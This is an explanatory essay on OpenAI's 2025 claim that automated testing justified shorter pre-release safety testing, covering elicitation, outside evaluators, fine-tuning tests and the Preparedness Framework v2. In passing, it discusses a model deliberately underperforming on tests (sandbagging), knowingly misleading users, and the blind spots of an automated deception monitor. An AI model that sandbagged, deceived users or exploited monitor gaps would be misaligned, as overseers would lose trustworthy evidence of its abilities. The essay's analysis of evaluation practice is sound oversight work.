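# Frontier AI developers' claims in 2025 that automated testing justifies shorter safety testing before release

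## What testing before release involves, and how long it took before 2025

Frontier AI developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before a release, their staff test whether the new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether the safeguards against such uses hold. In April 2025, OpenAI faced reports that it had cut the time for this work from months to days. It answered that automation had made the testing more efficient. The strength of that answer depends on what the testing involves, because software greatly speeds up some parts of it but barely affects others.

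The time in dispute is the pre-release window, which runs from testers' first access to a model until its public release.

### From checkpoint to release

During a model's development, the developer saves versions of it, called checkpoints. Testers usually start on checkpoints because the developer is still changing the model. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes, from the company's side, a trade-off in when to test. Testing an early checkpoint without safeguards shows the developer the model's underlying abilities while there is still time to act. But such a checkpoint is harder to use, tends to be less helpful and behaves differently from the eventual product, so findings can be out of date before release. Testing the released product avoids these drawbacks, but the developer then learns about problems after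 users have the model.

Much of the testing consists of automated evaluations, which are fixed sets of tasks or prompts that software runs and scores, often with another model as the grader. For its model o1, OpenAI (2024) used sets of harmful requests, with a grading model that checked each answer against the company's content policy. It also used more than a hundred hacking puzzles, in which o1 had to find a piece of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. The model got 12 attempts at each puzzle, with up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. Testing at this scale would be impractical by hand, and automation also lets a developer repeat the puzzles on every new checkpoint.

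People still have to build the tests and read the results. An OpenAI security expert judged by hand whether the harder puzzles required real skill. Automated graders also make mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the report published with the model on how it was tested and what was found, describes tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources. A few runs passed the automated grader, but staff who analysed them by hand found that the model had failed. It had, for instance, started a web server with the right interface but ignored the requirement to draw answers from a language model.

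That grader made the model look more capable than it was. The more dangerous error runs the other way, when a capable model fails because of a badly worded prompt or a tool it cannot operate. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training, and it is where much of the people's time goes. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, tested o1 before its release, and the report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) has an unusually plain account of the routine:

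1. Staff ran preliminary versions of the evaluations on a small development set of tasks and read the results for problems that might be holding the model back.
2. They changed the prompts and the test environments to deal with those problems.
3. They ran the full set.
4. Some problems remained, so they went back to the development set and worked on them again.
5. They ran the full set a second time, reviewed the results and wrote their report.

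Software does the runs in this list, and faster software shortens them. Between runs, people spend days reading, guessing and repairing, and nobody knows in advance how many rounds a new model will need. Afterwards, experts from the institute and two American security agencies read transcripts of the hacking tasks to judge what the scores meant for real attacks.

In human red-teaming, people, often domain experts, probe a model freely for harmful or unexpected behaviour. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this matters most where no reliable benchmark exists and developers do not yet know what a good one would measure. For example, red-teamers working on GPT-4o's speech found that the model sometimes unintentionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Someone had to hear this before anyone could think to test for it. OpenAI then built a classifier to cut off such output and an evaluation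 to check the classifier.

Models can also help with red-teaming by generating attacks or producing variations on a few dozen that people have written. OpenAI's *o1 system card* of September 2024, which covers the earlier models o1-preview and o1-mini, describes automated attacks that repeatedly reworked requests the models had refused, to try to get an answer. o1-preview resisted these attacks 44% of the time and o1-mini 15%. On OpenAI's standard set of harmful requests, o1-preview gave a safe answer 99.5% of the time. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but both tests were automated, and the adaptive attacks were far more informative than the fixed list. Automated tests can therefore differ greatly in strength. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told an audience in 2024 that human experts remained crucial for nuanced risks that automated methods might miss.

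Outside testers repeat some of this work with their own methods. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4, sometimes providing versions with fewer safeguards. These testers can run their test suites as fast as anyone, but first they need contracts, secure access and enough information to operate the model properly. OpenAI also reviews what they publish. Some of the work is inherently slow. When outside assessors checked OpenAI's methods for its gpt-oss models in 2025, the exchange took several weeks.

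When testers find a problem, the developer may have to fix it through further training or added filters, then test again. Software helps greatly with retesting. In testing o1-preview, people wrote most of their attacks against earlier versions, and OpenAI reran those attacks on the later one. Finding a fix that doesn't break something else takes longer, as does deciding whether to release the model. At OpenAI in 2024, evaluation results went to a Safety Advisory Group, which assigned a risk level in each of four areas and examined the data more closely when a score approached a threshold. OpenAI could release only models that the group rated "medium" or below after safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote this framework around automated "scalable evaluations" and slower "deep dives". The system card comes last and can lag behind the release. GPT-4o's appeared on 8 August 2024, nearly three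 months after the text version of the model.

### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its testers had up to six months, according to the Financial Times, as cited in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. They presumably spent some of that time inventing tests that later teams could reuse. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* lists reusable evaluations as one benefit of red-teaming, so some shortening of the testing period for the next model would be expected.

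GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was the first big test of OpenAI's new procedure for catastrophic risks. That July, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Three people familiar with the matter described pressure on the safety team. One of them said "We basically failed at the process" and complained that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch.

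OpenAI's response at the time differed from the one it gave a year later. A member of its preparedness team, which was in charge of these evaluations, confirmed that the tests had been done in a single week. He said this had been enough time to complete them, but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had prepared by doing dry runs in the weeks before and booking human evaluators in several cities so that they could start as soon as the model arrived. In April, it had also agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners" and would allocate more time in future.

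The case for the short window rested on preparation, and neither statement cited automation. Dry runs are a reasonable way to shorten testing, because the debugging can be done before the final model exists. The fallback was also sensible, because it meant the company wouldn't have to repair a model within days. But it could work only if the alarming result appeared during the week and someone recognised it, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

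GPT-4o was also tested well beyond that single week. OpenAI gave more than 100 external red-teamers access to successive checkpoints from early March to late June 2024, in four phases that grew from 10 people to 65. Much of this testing concerned the voice features, which OpenAI held back in May, and some of it took place after the text version launched. METR and Apollo Research, the two independent evaluators that OpenAI names in the system card, tested the model only after that launch. METR found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the ability to carry out long tasks alone, and Apollo thought catastrophic scheming unlikely. So the employees who had expected GPT-4o to pass seem to have been right. This is somewhat reassuring about the model, but less so about the testing procedure, which existed for cases where such expectations are wrong.

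### o1-preview and o1

OpenAI's o1-preview has the best-documented testing dates of any model released in 2024. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, received an early version on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September. METR stopped testing on 9 September, and OpenAI released the model on 12 September.

Within those two weeks, METR's agents, built on the new models, did no better on its main task suite than the best public model. But METR added that it could not confidently put an upper bound on the models' abilities. Small changes to the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and take many steps) had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR had time to run the suite but not to find out whether a poor score reflected the model or the set-up, which is most of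 what one wants to know when deciding whether to release a model.

The same thing happened with o1 that autumn. METR worked on an earlier checkpoint, and its agents reached roughly the level of people who had two hours per task. It estimated that around 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. More time would surely have helped, but METR also lacked information about the tool formats OpenAI had used in training, which the company could have supplied in an afternoon. OpenAI accepted the general point and wrote that readers should treat its own evaluations as a lower bound on the risk.

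The two government institutes tested o1 during what they called "a limited period of access", without giving dates. Their version lacked some of the planned safeguards and had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, which they partly worked around. It solved 45% of 40 public hacking challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the findings as preliminary and states that more time and resources could have broadened the conclusions. Their technical report adds that users would probably find more ways to improve the model's performance.

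On some of OpenAI's own tests, o1 did worse than its predecessor, solving 13% of college-level hacking puzzles where o1-preview had solved 25%. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained online that the company had run the risk evaluations on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well than the released model. The blogger Zvi objected in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the evaluations were meant to find out whether o1 had dangerous capabilities before its release. OpenAI had partly disclosed the difference, since o1's system card called the tested model "near-final" and warned that the production model's numbers might vary. But few readers would have taken "near-final" to mean noticeably weaker, and Zvi's objection seems right. Roon attributed the mismatch to fast progress, which meant the company had to write more of these cards. If so, OpenAI's haste made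 the card less accurate about which model it described.

### Testing time, outside access and time to act

Reports about "testing time" often conflate the developer's total testing time, an outside tester's access, and the time left to act on findings. All three can be roughly worked out for o1-preview. External red-teamers had various versions for about six weeks, from early August to mid-September, and OpenAI also ran its own evaluations throughout training. METR, a key outside tester, first got access to a version of the model 17 days before release and to o1-preview itself nine days before. Its testing ended three days before launch, so it had six days with o1-preview itself, and OpenAI had three days to respond to its findings before release.

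The information on the other cases is less complete. For GPT-4o, OpenAI reports months of testing in total, the final risk evaluations took a week, and METR and Apollo had no access before the text launch. Red-teamers had access to o1 from October until early December, and OpenAI released it on 5 December. The two institutes shared their findings with OpenAI before the release, but neither they nor OpenAI published how long before, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have had time to fix a problem the institutes found.

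Faster testing software shortens the developer's own test runs. It gives outside testers more time only if the developer hands over the model sooner, and it leaves more time to act on findings only if the release date doesn't move earlier.

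## OpenAI's reply to the April 2025 report on o3 testing

In April 2025, OpenAI was about to release o3, the successor to o1. On 11 April, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that the company had cut its safety testing from months to days. According to eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing processes, staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to evaluate new models, and the tests had become less thorough, with too little time and too few resources to find and reduce risks. Some testers were getting less than a week for o3, compared with the six months testers had for GPT-4. OpenAI wanted to release o3 as early as the following week, and it did.

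People familiar with the matter blamed the shorter testing on competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI. One person testing o3 called the haste "reckless" and said OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology was less important.

### What the anonymous accounts can establish

The report had eight sources, which is a lot for a story like this, and OpenAI accepted its central claim that testing now took less time. The company disputed only whether this was a problem. The shortening is therefore about as well established as it could be without internal records.

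The size of the change is much less certain. Criddle doesn't report how many o3 testers had less than a week, which tests they ran or how long OpenAI's own staff had been working on the model. She also compares GPT-4's whole testing period with the access that "some testers" had to o3, which is probably close to the shortest anyone had. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), published the same day, omits the "some testers" qualification and says OpenAI gives "just days" where it used to allow months.

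Individual testers also see only their own part of the work. METR and the other outside testers of o1-preview could all have truthfully described their access to a reporter, some reporting days and others weeks. Accounts of GPT-4o's testing could vary in the same way. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a submission to an OECD reporting scheme, states that outside red-teamers had snapshots of GPT-4o for several months before deployment. That is a generous count, since the text version launched little more than two months after that red-teaming began. People who are unhappy with a process are also more likely to talk to a journalist. Their judgement that the testing was reckless deserves some weight because they were close to the work, but readers can't check it. METR described its access to o3 under its own name only after the model was released.

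One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Some of the o3 testers would have finished long before that point.

The example's relevance to o3 depends on why the discovery took two months, but the tester didn't explain that or name the capabilities. If nobody had thought to look, a later team could add the capability to its list and have software check for it on the first day. But if the capability appeared only after weeks of work on prompts and tools, a later team might need weeks again, because a new model can respond differently to the same ones. Either way, a list based on GPT-4 would be little help in finding a dangerous ability that GPT-4 never had. The example is therefore weak evidence against quick retesting for known dangers, but fairly strong evidence against relying on a few days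 of testing to find new ones.

### What OpenAI claimed

OpenAI's reply takes up only a few sentences of the article, mostly in Criddle's paraphrase:

- OpenAI had made its evaluation processes more efficient, including through automated tests, and this had reduced timeframes.
- There was no agreed recipe for approaches such as fine-tuning, but the company was confident that its methods were the best it could do and that its reports made them transparent.
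- It had thoroughly tested its models and mitigated their risks, especially the catastrophic ones.
- The checkpoints it tested were "basically identical" to what it launched.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, added that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

Readers could take three claims from OpenAI's reply: that the same tests now take less time because software runs them, that automated tests can replace human probing, and that the shorter testing period is long enough for a sound release decision. The first claim could be true even if the third is false, for instance if the tests that took months are not the ones that software speeds up.

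OpenAI came close to explicitly making the efficiency claim. The claim is plausible for known problems, since reusing tests built from red-teamers' findings should save a developer a lot of time. In an earlier safety update, OpenAI described doing this with GPT-4o, turning weaknesses in early checkpoints into evaluations for later ones.

Automated tests were only one of the efficiencies, and OpenAI didn't name the others. Dropping tests would also reduce timeframes, and OpenAI didn't say that it was still running the same tests as before, which the eight sources disputed when they described the work as less thorough.

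OpenAI didn't claim that automated tests could replace human testers, at least in the words that the Financial Times printed. Readers could easily infer that claim, because the complaint was about how much time people had, and automated tests answer it only if they can do those people's work. Later summaries made the reply sound stronger than it was. Windows Central wrote that OpenAI had "improved" its safety processes by automating some tests and could therefore allocate less time, but left out the other efficiencies that OpenAI had mentioned without naming. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* said that OpenAI "follows best practices", whereas OpenAI had said that the field had no agreed recipe and that it was confident its methods were the best it could do.

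The o1 system card gives an example of how far automation can replace human reading. OpenAI had GPT-4o read about 100,000 answers from o1-preview, together with the reasoning behind them, and look for cases where the model had knowingly misled the user. It flagged 0.17% of the answers. People could hardly have read all of this before a release, so the review wouldn't have happened without automation. However, OpenAI had validated the monitor on a small internal set of examples, where it was right 92% of the time. That figure doesn't separate false alarms from missed deceptions, and when deception is this rare, a monitor could miss most of it and still be right about nearly every answer. To find out how much it missed, people would have to read a sample of the answers it didn't flag. The monitor also looked only for the kind of behaviour its instructions described.

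Heidecke did claim that the testing was adequate, but his talk of a balance between speed and thoroughness suggests that OpenAI had accepted somewhat less thorough testing in exchange for speed. If software really ran the same tests faster, the company would have gained speed without losing any thoroughness, and there would be nothing to balance. Trading some thoroughness for speed can be reasonable, but it is a different defence from efficiency and needs an argument about how much thoroughness is enough.

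OpenAI supported none of these claims with a figure or a comparison. It could have published how long its main evaluations took for GPT-4 and for o3. Better still, it could have reported how quickly its current tests detected the dangerous capabilities that emerged two months into GPT-4's testing. That would have tested the claims about both efficiency and substitution without revealing much about the new model. The only documents it mentioned were its existing reports. When a journalist asked about the story the following week, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company had just published, and suggested it was unfair to describe the testing as reduced.

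### The missing tests of fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of data. To measure how much a model could help someone make a virus more transmissible, testers can fine-tune it on specialised virology data and then test the result. This gives a better estimate of what a skilled misuser could get from the model. The ordinary version may score lower because it refuses to answer or because its training didn't cover the task well.

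In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI had promised to measure risk on the "worst known case" of each model. It would test base models with carefully tailored prompts, and also versions fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse, without any safeguards. It would repeat the tests as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including after a major algorithmic breakthrough or whenever effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) had more than doubled. The o1 series, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, looks like a good candidate for such a breakthrough.

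The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had kept this promise only in a limited way, fine-tuning an older, less capable model and never reporting how o1 or o3-mini would score if fine-tuned the same way. The Decoder found one relevant result in the o3-mini safety report, for GPT-4o on a specific biological task, and none for newer models.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was the main critic on this point. He admired OpenAI's promise to test such task-specific versions of its models. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, he wrote that no other company had made this commitment, but that OpenAI's public reports didn't make clear whether it was following through. He told the Financial Times that the public deserved to know if OpenAI wasn't doing the tests, and that companies that skip them could be underestimating the worst risks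 of their models.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, went further in a comment on Adler's post. He recalled saying in 2022, when his team was starting work on tests for dangerous capabilities, that the tests would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of them. Presumably he meant that a low score would reassure people who ought to be worried. "Useless" seems too strong, since a developer still learns something important when a model does alarmingly well without fine-tuning, but a low score without fine-tuning is weak evidence of safety.

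Another commenter objected that nobody can test the most capable version of a model at release, because users will later build better scaffolds and better specialised versions. This is true, and it limits what any test before release can show. But someone pointed out in reply that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

OpenAI's answer, that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning tests, is partly fair. A badly fine-tuned model may do no better than the original, and its score would then mean little. The work is also expensive because it takes outside experts, purpose-built data sets, engineers and computing power. But OpenAI had made its promise without waiting for an agreed recipe, and it had already fine-tuned GPT-4o for such tests in some way. It didn't explain why that method wouldn't work for o1. It may have had good technical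 reasons or unpublished results. Zvi quoted a passage at the time from the o1 card that listed "custom post-training" among the techniques for testing the worst case, so OpenAI may have done some of this work without reporting separate scores.

Automation has little to do with this dispute. Most of the work in a fine-tuning test is preparing the data and training the model, which faster test software doesn't speed up. If OpenAI skipped the test for o1 and o3-mini, automation doesn't explain the time that saved.

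GPT-4's six months of testing are not much of a standard here. The *GPT-4 System Card* explicitly left custom fine-tuning out of scope, and OpenAI did not promise to do it until nine months after releasing the model. Adler was therefore asking OpenAI to keep that promise, not to return to the long testing periods of 2023.

Later in 2025, OpenAI did run such tests on gpt-oss, its models with freely downloadable weights, and published a paper on maliciously fine-tuning them. METR (2025) reviewed the methods and asked which scores would have counted as dangerous. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for high biological and chemical capability. It didn't share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them, so outsiders couldn't check how it got from the scores to its conclusion.

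### Whether the tested checkpoints were "basically identical"

A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to release a model that differs from the one the company evaluated. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints it tested were "basically identical" to the released models.

The o1 system card allows a partial check. In it, OpenAI names two versions of the model, a near-final checkpoint and the one it released on 5 December 2024, both with the same base model. Between the two, OpenAI made what it called incremental improvements in following instructions and formats, and it judged that the earlier results still applied. It ran its tests for refusals and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) on the released version, but the external red-teaming and the evaluations for catastrophic risks used the earlier checkpoint.

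OpenAI may well have been right that the two versions were "basically identical", if that means they knew roughly the same things. But instruction-following and formatting matter a great deal in testing. METR had already judged that most of the failures it saw in o1 were probably spurious, some because of faulty tool use. So the improvements OpenAI described as incremental were the kind that could raise scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

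Roon, the OpenAI employee who had confirmed the mismatch in December, also argued that these evaluations were meant to certify that models weren't dangerous, rather than to show off what they could do. I think this makes matters worse, because testing a weaker version would hurt a company's advertising but make it easier to certify the model as safe. OpenAI had warned that its results were only a lower bound on the risk, and Zvi pointed out that deciding a model is safe requires an upper bound. He sent OpenAI his draft and asked which results applied to the released model, but had received no substantive response more than two days later.

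Developers can still test early checkpoints and then repeat what they can on the final version, which is where automation should help most. If software had made the hacking puzzles and similar evaluations quick, OpenAI could have rerun them on the released o1 and published both sets of scores. Similar scores would have shown that the checkpoints were "basically identical". Roon's excuse about the number of cards to write is hard to reconcile with the claim that automation had made thorough testing fast, although the o1 card came four months before the reply and automation may have improved in between.

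### Time to think, and the lack of a duty to disclose

Responding to the Financial Times report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued more generally that testers can't see what a new model is capable of unless they have time to think, adapt to it, probe it and build tools for it. He credited OpenAI for its early record on release decisions and for the people working on safety there, but he thought it was impossible to do this kind of testing properly in just a few days.

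OpenAI's reply doesn't address Mowshowitz's point. Faster software would shorten the test runs, but he was talking about the work between them. His earlier criticism of the o1 system card shows why this work mattered to him. He worried that testers who hadn't got the tools working would underestimate a model, so OpenAI could rate it "medium" and release it when modest adjustments would make it "high".

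"Impossible" is too strong as a general rule. OpenAI's hurried evaluations of GPT-4o don't seem to have missed anything serious. When a new model behaves much like the last one, testers can reuse most of their thinking and tools. METR couldn't do that with o1 because it didn't know the model's tool formats. The number of days needed therefore depends on how different the new model is, which testers only find out once they have it. This is an argument for some slack in the schedule. Five days after the article appeared, Adler used his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, to propose a "minimum testing period" for frontier models.

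A few months earlier, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had recommended more emphasis on earlier testing and better forecasting of capabilities, rather than more testing just before release. Its reason was that developing a powerful model and using it inside the company can already put the public at risk. If that's right, the number of days of testing before release is a poor measure of safety, and both OpenAI and its critics were paying too much attention to it.

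Testing during development could have given OpenAI a better defence than automation. A company that has tested a model carefully throughout development may need only a short check at the end, and OpenAI's 2023 framework had promised evaluations before, during and after training. But OpenAI's reply did not include the dates or results of the earlier tests on o3, which it would have needed to make that case.

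Kokotajlo told the Financial Times that no regulation required companies to keep the public informed about "all the scary capabilities" of their models, and that under pressure to race each other they wouldn't stop making them more capable. OpenAI came closest to answering him when it said that its reports made its methods transparent. The remark had some merit, since critics could identify the missing fine-tuning results and the difference between o1's checkpoints partly because OpenAI had published system cards. But the company decided what went into those cards, and the Financial Times and its readers had no document showing how much time automation had saved. The newspaper noted that the EU's AI Act would force companies to run safety tests on their most powerful models from later that year, but Kokotajlo's complaint was about whether the public would learn what the tests found.

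## OpenAI's framework of 15 April 2025: automated tests first, expert checks when asked for

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework four days after the Financial Times report and a day before it released o3. The framework sets out how the company tests models for catastrophic risks and how it acts on the results. It contains a procedure for using automated tests and OpenAI's fullest written argument for relying on them. OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

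### Why OpenAI wanted tests that scale

OpenAI wrote that it could now improve its models more often, because advances in reasoning unlocked new abilities with less training than earlier models had needed. It therefore wanted evaluations that could keep up with the pace of releases. The framework's "scalable evaluations" are automated tests that measure a proxy for a dangerous ability. Its "deep dives" are slower checks on those tests, such as red-teaming by experts, laboratory studies or assessments by independent organisations. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the framework, describes a growing suite of automated tests and promises that experts will keep checking whether these are "measuring the right things".

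Experts in the field wrote OpenAI's biological tests, and experts still check the automated tests. The framework mainly changes the stage at which they are involved, and OpenAI didn't claim that automation had replaced people.

OpenAI was responding to a real problem with version 1 of the framework, from 2023, which used growth in effective compute as one trigger for new tests. If a modest amount of extra training can now produce a jump in ability, growth in compute is a poor guide to when tests are needed, and it is safer to test every release, though OpenAI could hardly run a laboratory study for each one.

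But the same advances are a reason to distrust the automated tests, since a test written for earlier models can miss abilities that a new training method unexpectedly produces. OpenAI also treats the pace of its releases as given, though it sets that pace itself. A company whose expert checks take two months could release models less often. Competition makes this unattractive, so the need for faster tests comes from competition as well as from reasoning models.

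### From test scores to a decision

The framework tracks three kinds of ability: helping to create biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. For each, OpenAI defines two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model counts as High in biology, for example, if it meaningfully helps a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI can't safely observe this directly, so it relies on proxies, such as questions about troubleshooting laboratory work.

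Before a release, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Staff run the whole set of scalable evaluations. To approximate what an attacker could get from the model, they use its strongest settings, the best scaffolds available and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds.
2. Each evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical.
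3. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, with any observations that should affect how people read them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group.
4. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards. If the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds, it can find that the model hasn't crossed and recommend no further action. If it wants more evidence, it can ask for a deep dive.
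5. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and they can do so without the group. The board can reverse it.

A model can therefore pass through the whole procedure without any expert probing it. OpenAI promised "periodic" deep dives, but no rule requires one for any particular release or limits the time between them. Even when a model's scores suggest it is near Critical, the group still decides when to ask for a deep dive.

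Testing by outsiders is also conditional. OpenAI will work with third parties if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". It gave several outside organisations early access to o3, according to its system card for o3 and o4-mini, the first it issued under version 2 of the framework. This was more than the framework required, so a team with less time could do less and still comply.

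This leaves a lot to the judgement of the Safety Advisory Group. In *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, the newsletter Obsolete reported that the group had been working under a new leader for two months, and criticised OpenAI for not being open about who was in charge of safety. An anonymous former employee told the newsletter that they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised on safety or whether it had done it. One such account is weak evidence, and the framework does let employees ask for a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation. The public can't ask for this, but OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for major releases.

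Another limitation of periodic deep dives is that they check a test on one model, and OpenAI then relies on that test for later models. Suppose experts confirm that a model with a low score on hacking puzzles is of little use in a real attack. The next model might get the same low score because it can't operate the puzzles' tools, yet be much better at finding flaws in source code. The score would look just as reassuring, even though the experts' finding no longer applied.

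### A model just below the threshold

OpenAI's framework contains no numerical thresholds, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the indicative threshold on a set of hacking tasks is 60%, and a quick run scores 52%. The Safety Advisory Group can find that the model hasn't crossed the threshold and stop there. But if staff spend another two weeks repairing tools and improving prompts, and this adds 10 points, the same model scores 62% and crosses the threshold. The group then has to consider whether the model needs safeguards before release. The model is no more dangerous than it was two weeks earlier, and its score rose only because staff tested it better.

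A gain of 10 points is realistic, because the o1 checkpoint that was worse at following instructions scored 12 points below its predecessor on college-level hacking puzzles.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem in the framework, describing any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use. In the example, the quick run shows that the model can do at least 52% of the tasks. To clear the model, OpenAI needs reason to believe that it couldn't reach 60%, which a lower bound of 52% doesn't provide.

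In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, argued that a developer can turn the lower bound into an upper bound by adding a safety buffer to the score. The buffer is a conservative estimate of how much the score would rise with better elicitation or better tests. The developer treats the model as having crossed the threshold if its score plus the buffer reaches or exceeds it. With a 10-point buffer and a 60% threshold, any model scoring 50% or more counts as having crossed, including the one at 52%.

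A buffer also produces false alarms. It would flag a model at 51% even if further work could add only 3 points. But OpenAI could settle such a case with a deep dive, and an unnecessary deep dive is much less serious than releasing a dangerous model without the right safeguards.

OpenAI may already allow for this. It writes that it incorporates the uncertainty into its assessments, and it may have set its thresholds low enough to contain a buffer. The Safety Advisory Group could also decide that a score of 52% was too close and ask for more work. But the framework doesn't specify the size of any buffer or how close is too close. OpenAI does suggest something like a buffer for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in tests. One option is to assume a conservative upper bound on what the model would otherwise have scored. For a release decision, it makes little difference whether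 a score is too low because the model held back or because the testers gave it a bad prompt.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that the amount of testing made automated evaluations inevitable, but he thought it "super unwise" to rely on them alone anywhere near the borderline. He wanted OpenAI to complement them with generous use of deep dives. Under his rule, experts would test the model at 52%. They wouldn't necessarily test a model whose broken tools held its score to 30%, because it wouldn't look borderline. Somebody would have to read the failed runs to catch that problem.

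Stein-Perlman also applied the idea of a buffer to the timing of tests. OpenAI had rushed evaluations in the past to avoid delaying a release. He thought that delays were costly and usually unnecessary, and that a company unwilling to accept them would do better to add a buffer than to squeeze all its testing in before launch. A buffer would also strengthen the argument that thorough testing during development makes a short final check enough, because it allows for capabilities that later training and better elicitation might add. But that argument depends on the size of the buffer, so OpenAI would have had to publish the size and explain how it was chosen.

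### How often the tests are right

OpenAI writes that it wants evaluations with high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of flagged models that have reached the dangerous level, and recall is the share of models at that level that the test flags. Recall matters more in OpenAI's procedure because a deep dive can correct the mistake if a test flags a harmless model, but the process may stop if the test misses a dangerous one.

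The framework gives no figures for precision or recall, and no deep-dive results confirming a scalable evaluation. OpenAI refers readers to earlier system cards for details of the tests. Mowshowitz understood why the company didn't want to commit to a fixed set of tests, but he found it very difficult to judge how much to trust them without knowing what they were, why OpenAI had chosen them and what they might be missing.

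OpenAI could not measure recall directly, because doing so required models known to have reached a dangerous level, and by its own account none of its models had. Even a few successes would not establish that recall was high. Tests that catch only 55% of dangerous models would still flag all of the first five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

Stein-Perlman pointed out that the High threshold for biology doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Two experts could therefore agree about everything a model can do but disagree about whether it reaches the threshold, and so about whether the test missed a dangerous model.

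OpenAI could have published weaker evidence, such as how far the scores of a model already on the market rose between the first quick run and the end of a long elicitation effort. That would have given readers some idea of how large a buffer the next model needed. OpenAI could also have shown how closely past scores had tracked the findings of expert studies. It may well have such data, since it must have had some basis for setting the thresholds, but it did not publish that basis, nor did it later do so with gpt-oss.

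### What version 2 dropped

In version 1, OpenAI promised to test models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. Under version 2, testers are instead to match the access an attacker is likely to have, with fine-tuning given as an example for models whose weights OpenAI releases. OpenAI no longer makes the general promise to test fine-tuned versions of models that people can use only through its own service.

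There is a reasonable case for this, since most attackers can't retrain a model that stays on OpenAI's servers, and the framework treats offering fine-tuning to customers as a change that can require a new assessment. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights, it tested fine-tuned versions. Mowshowitz liked the idea of tailoring tests to the expected conditions, but he pointed out that a model that passes is cleared only for those conditions, so OpenAI has to test again if they change.

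But fine-tuning also helps testers discover abilities that a model doesn't readily show. After release, users may reach the same abilities through better prompts or tools. Version 2 requires tests on a model version that rarely refuses, but this solves only part of the problem, because a model can also score badly for reasons unrelated to refusals.

OpenAI didn't mention the narrower promise in its list of changes. The relevant entry describes the new text as more detail on elicitation, and Mowshowitz warned readers that the list was incomplete. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who had pressed the company on fine-tuning, wrote on X that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments". Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that he was still glad overall to see an update that had probably taken a lot of work and wasn't strictly required.

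Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI had ignored the fine-tuning promise under version 1. That is slightly overstated, given the published biological result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o, but he is probably right that the new wording changed the framework's text more than OpenAI's practice. The change did, however, remove the standard that Adler had been holding the company to.

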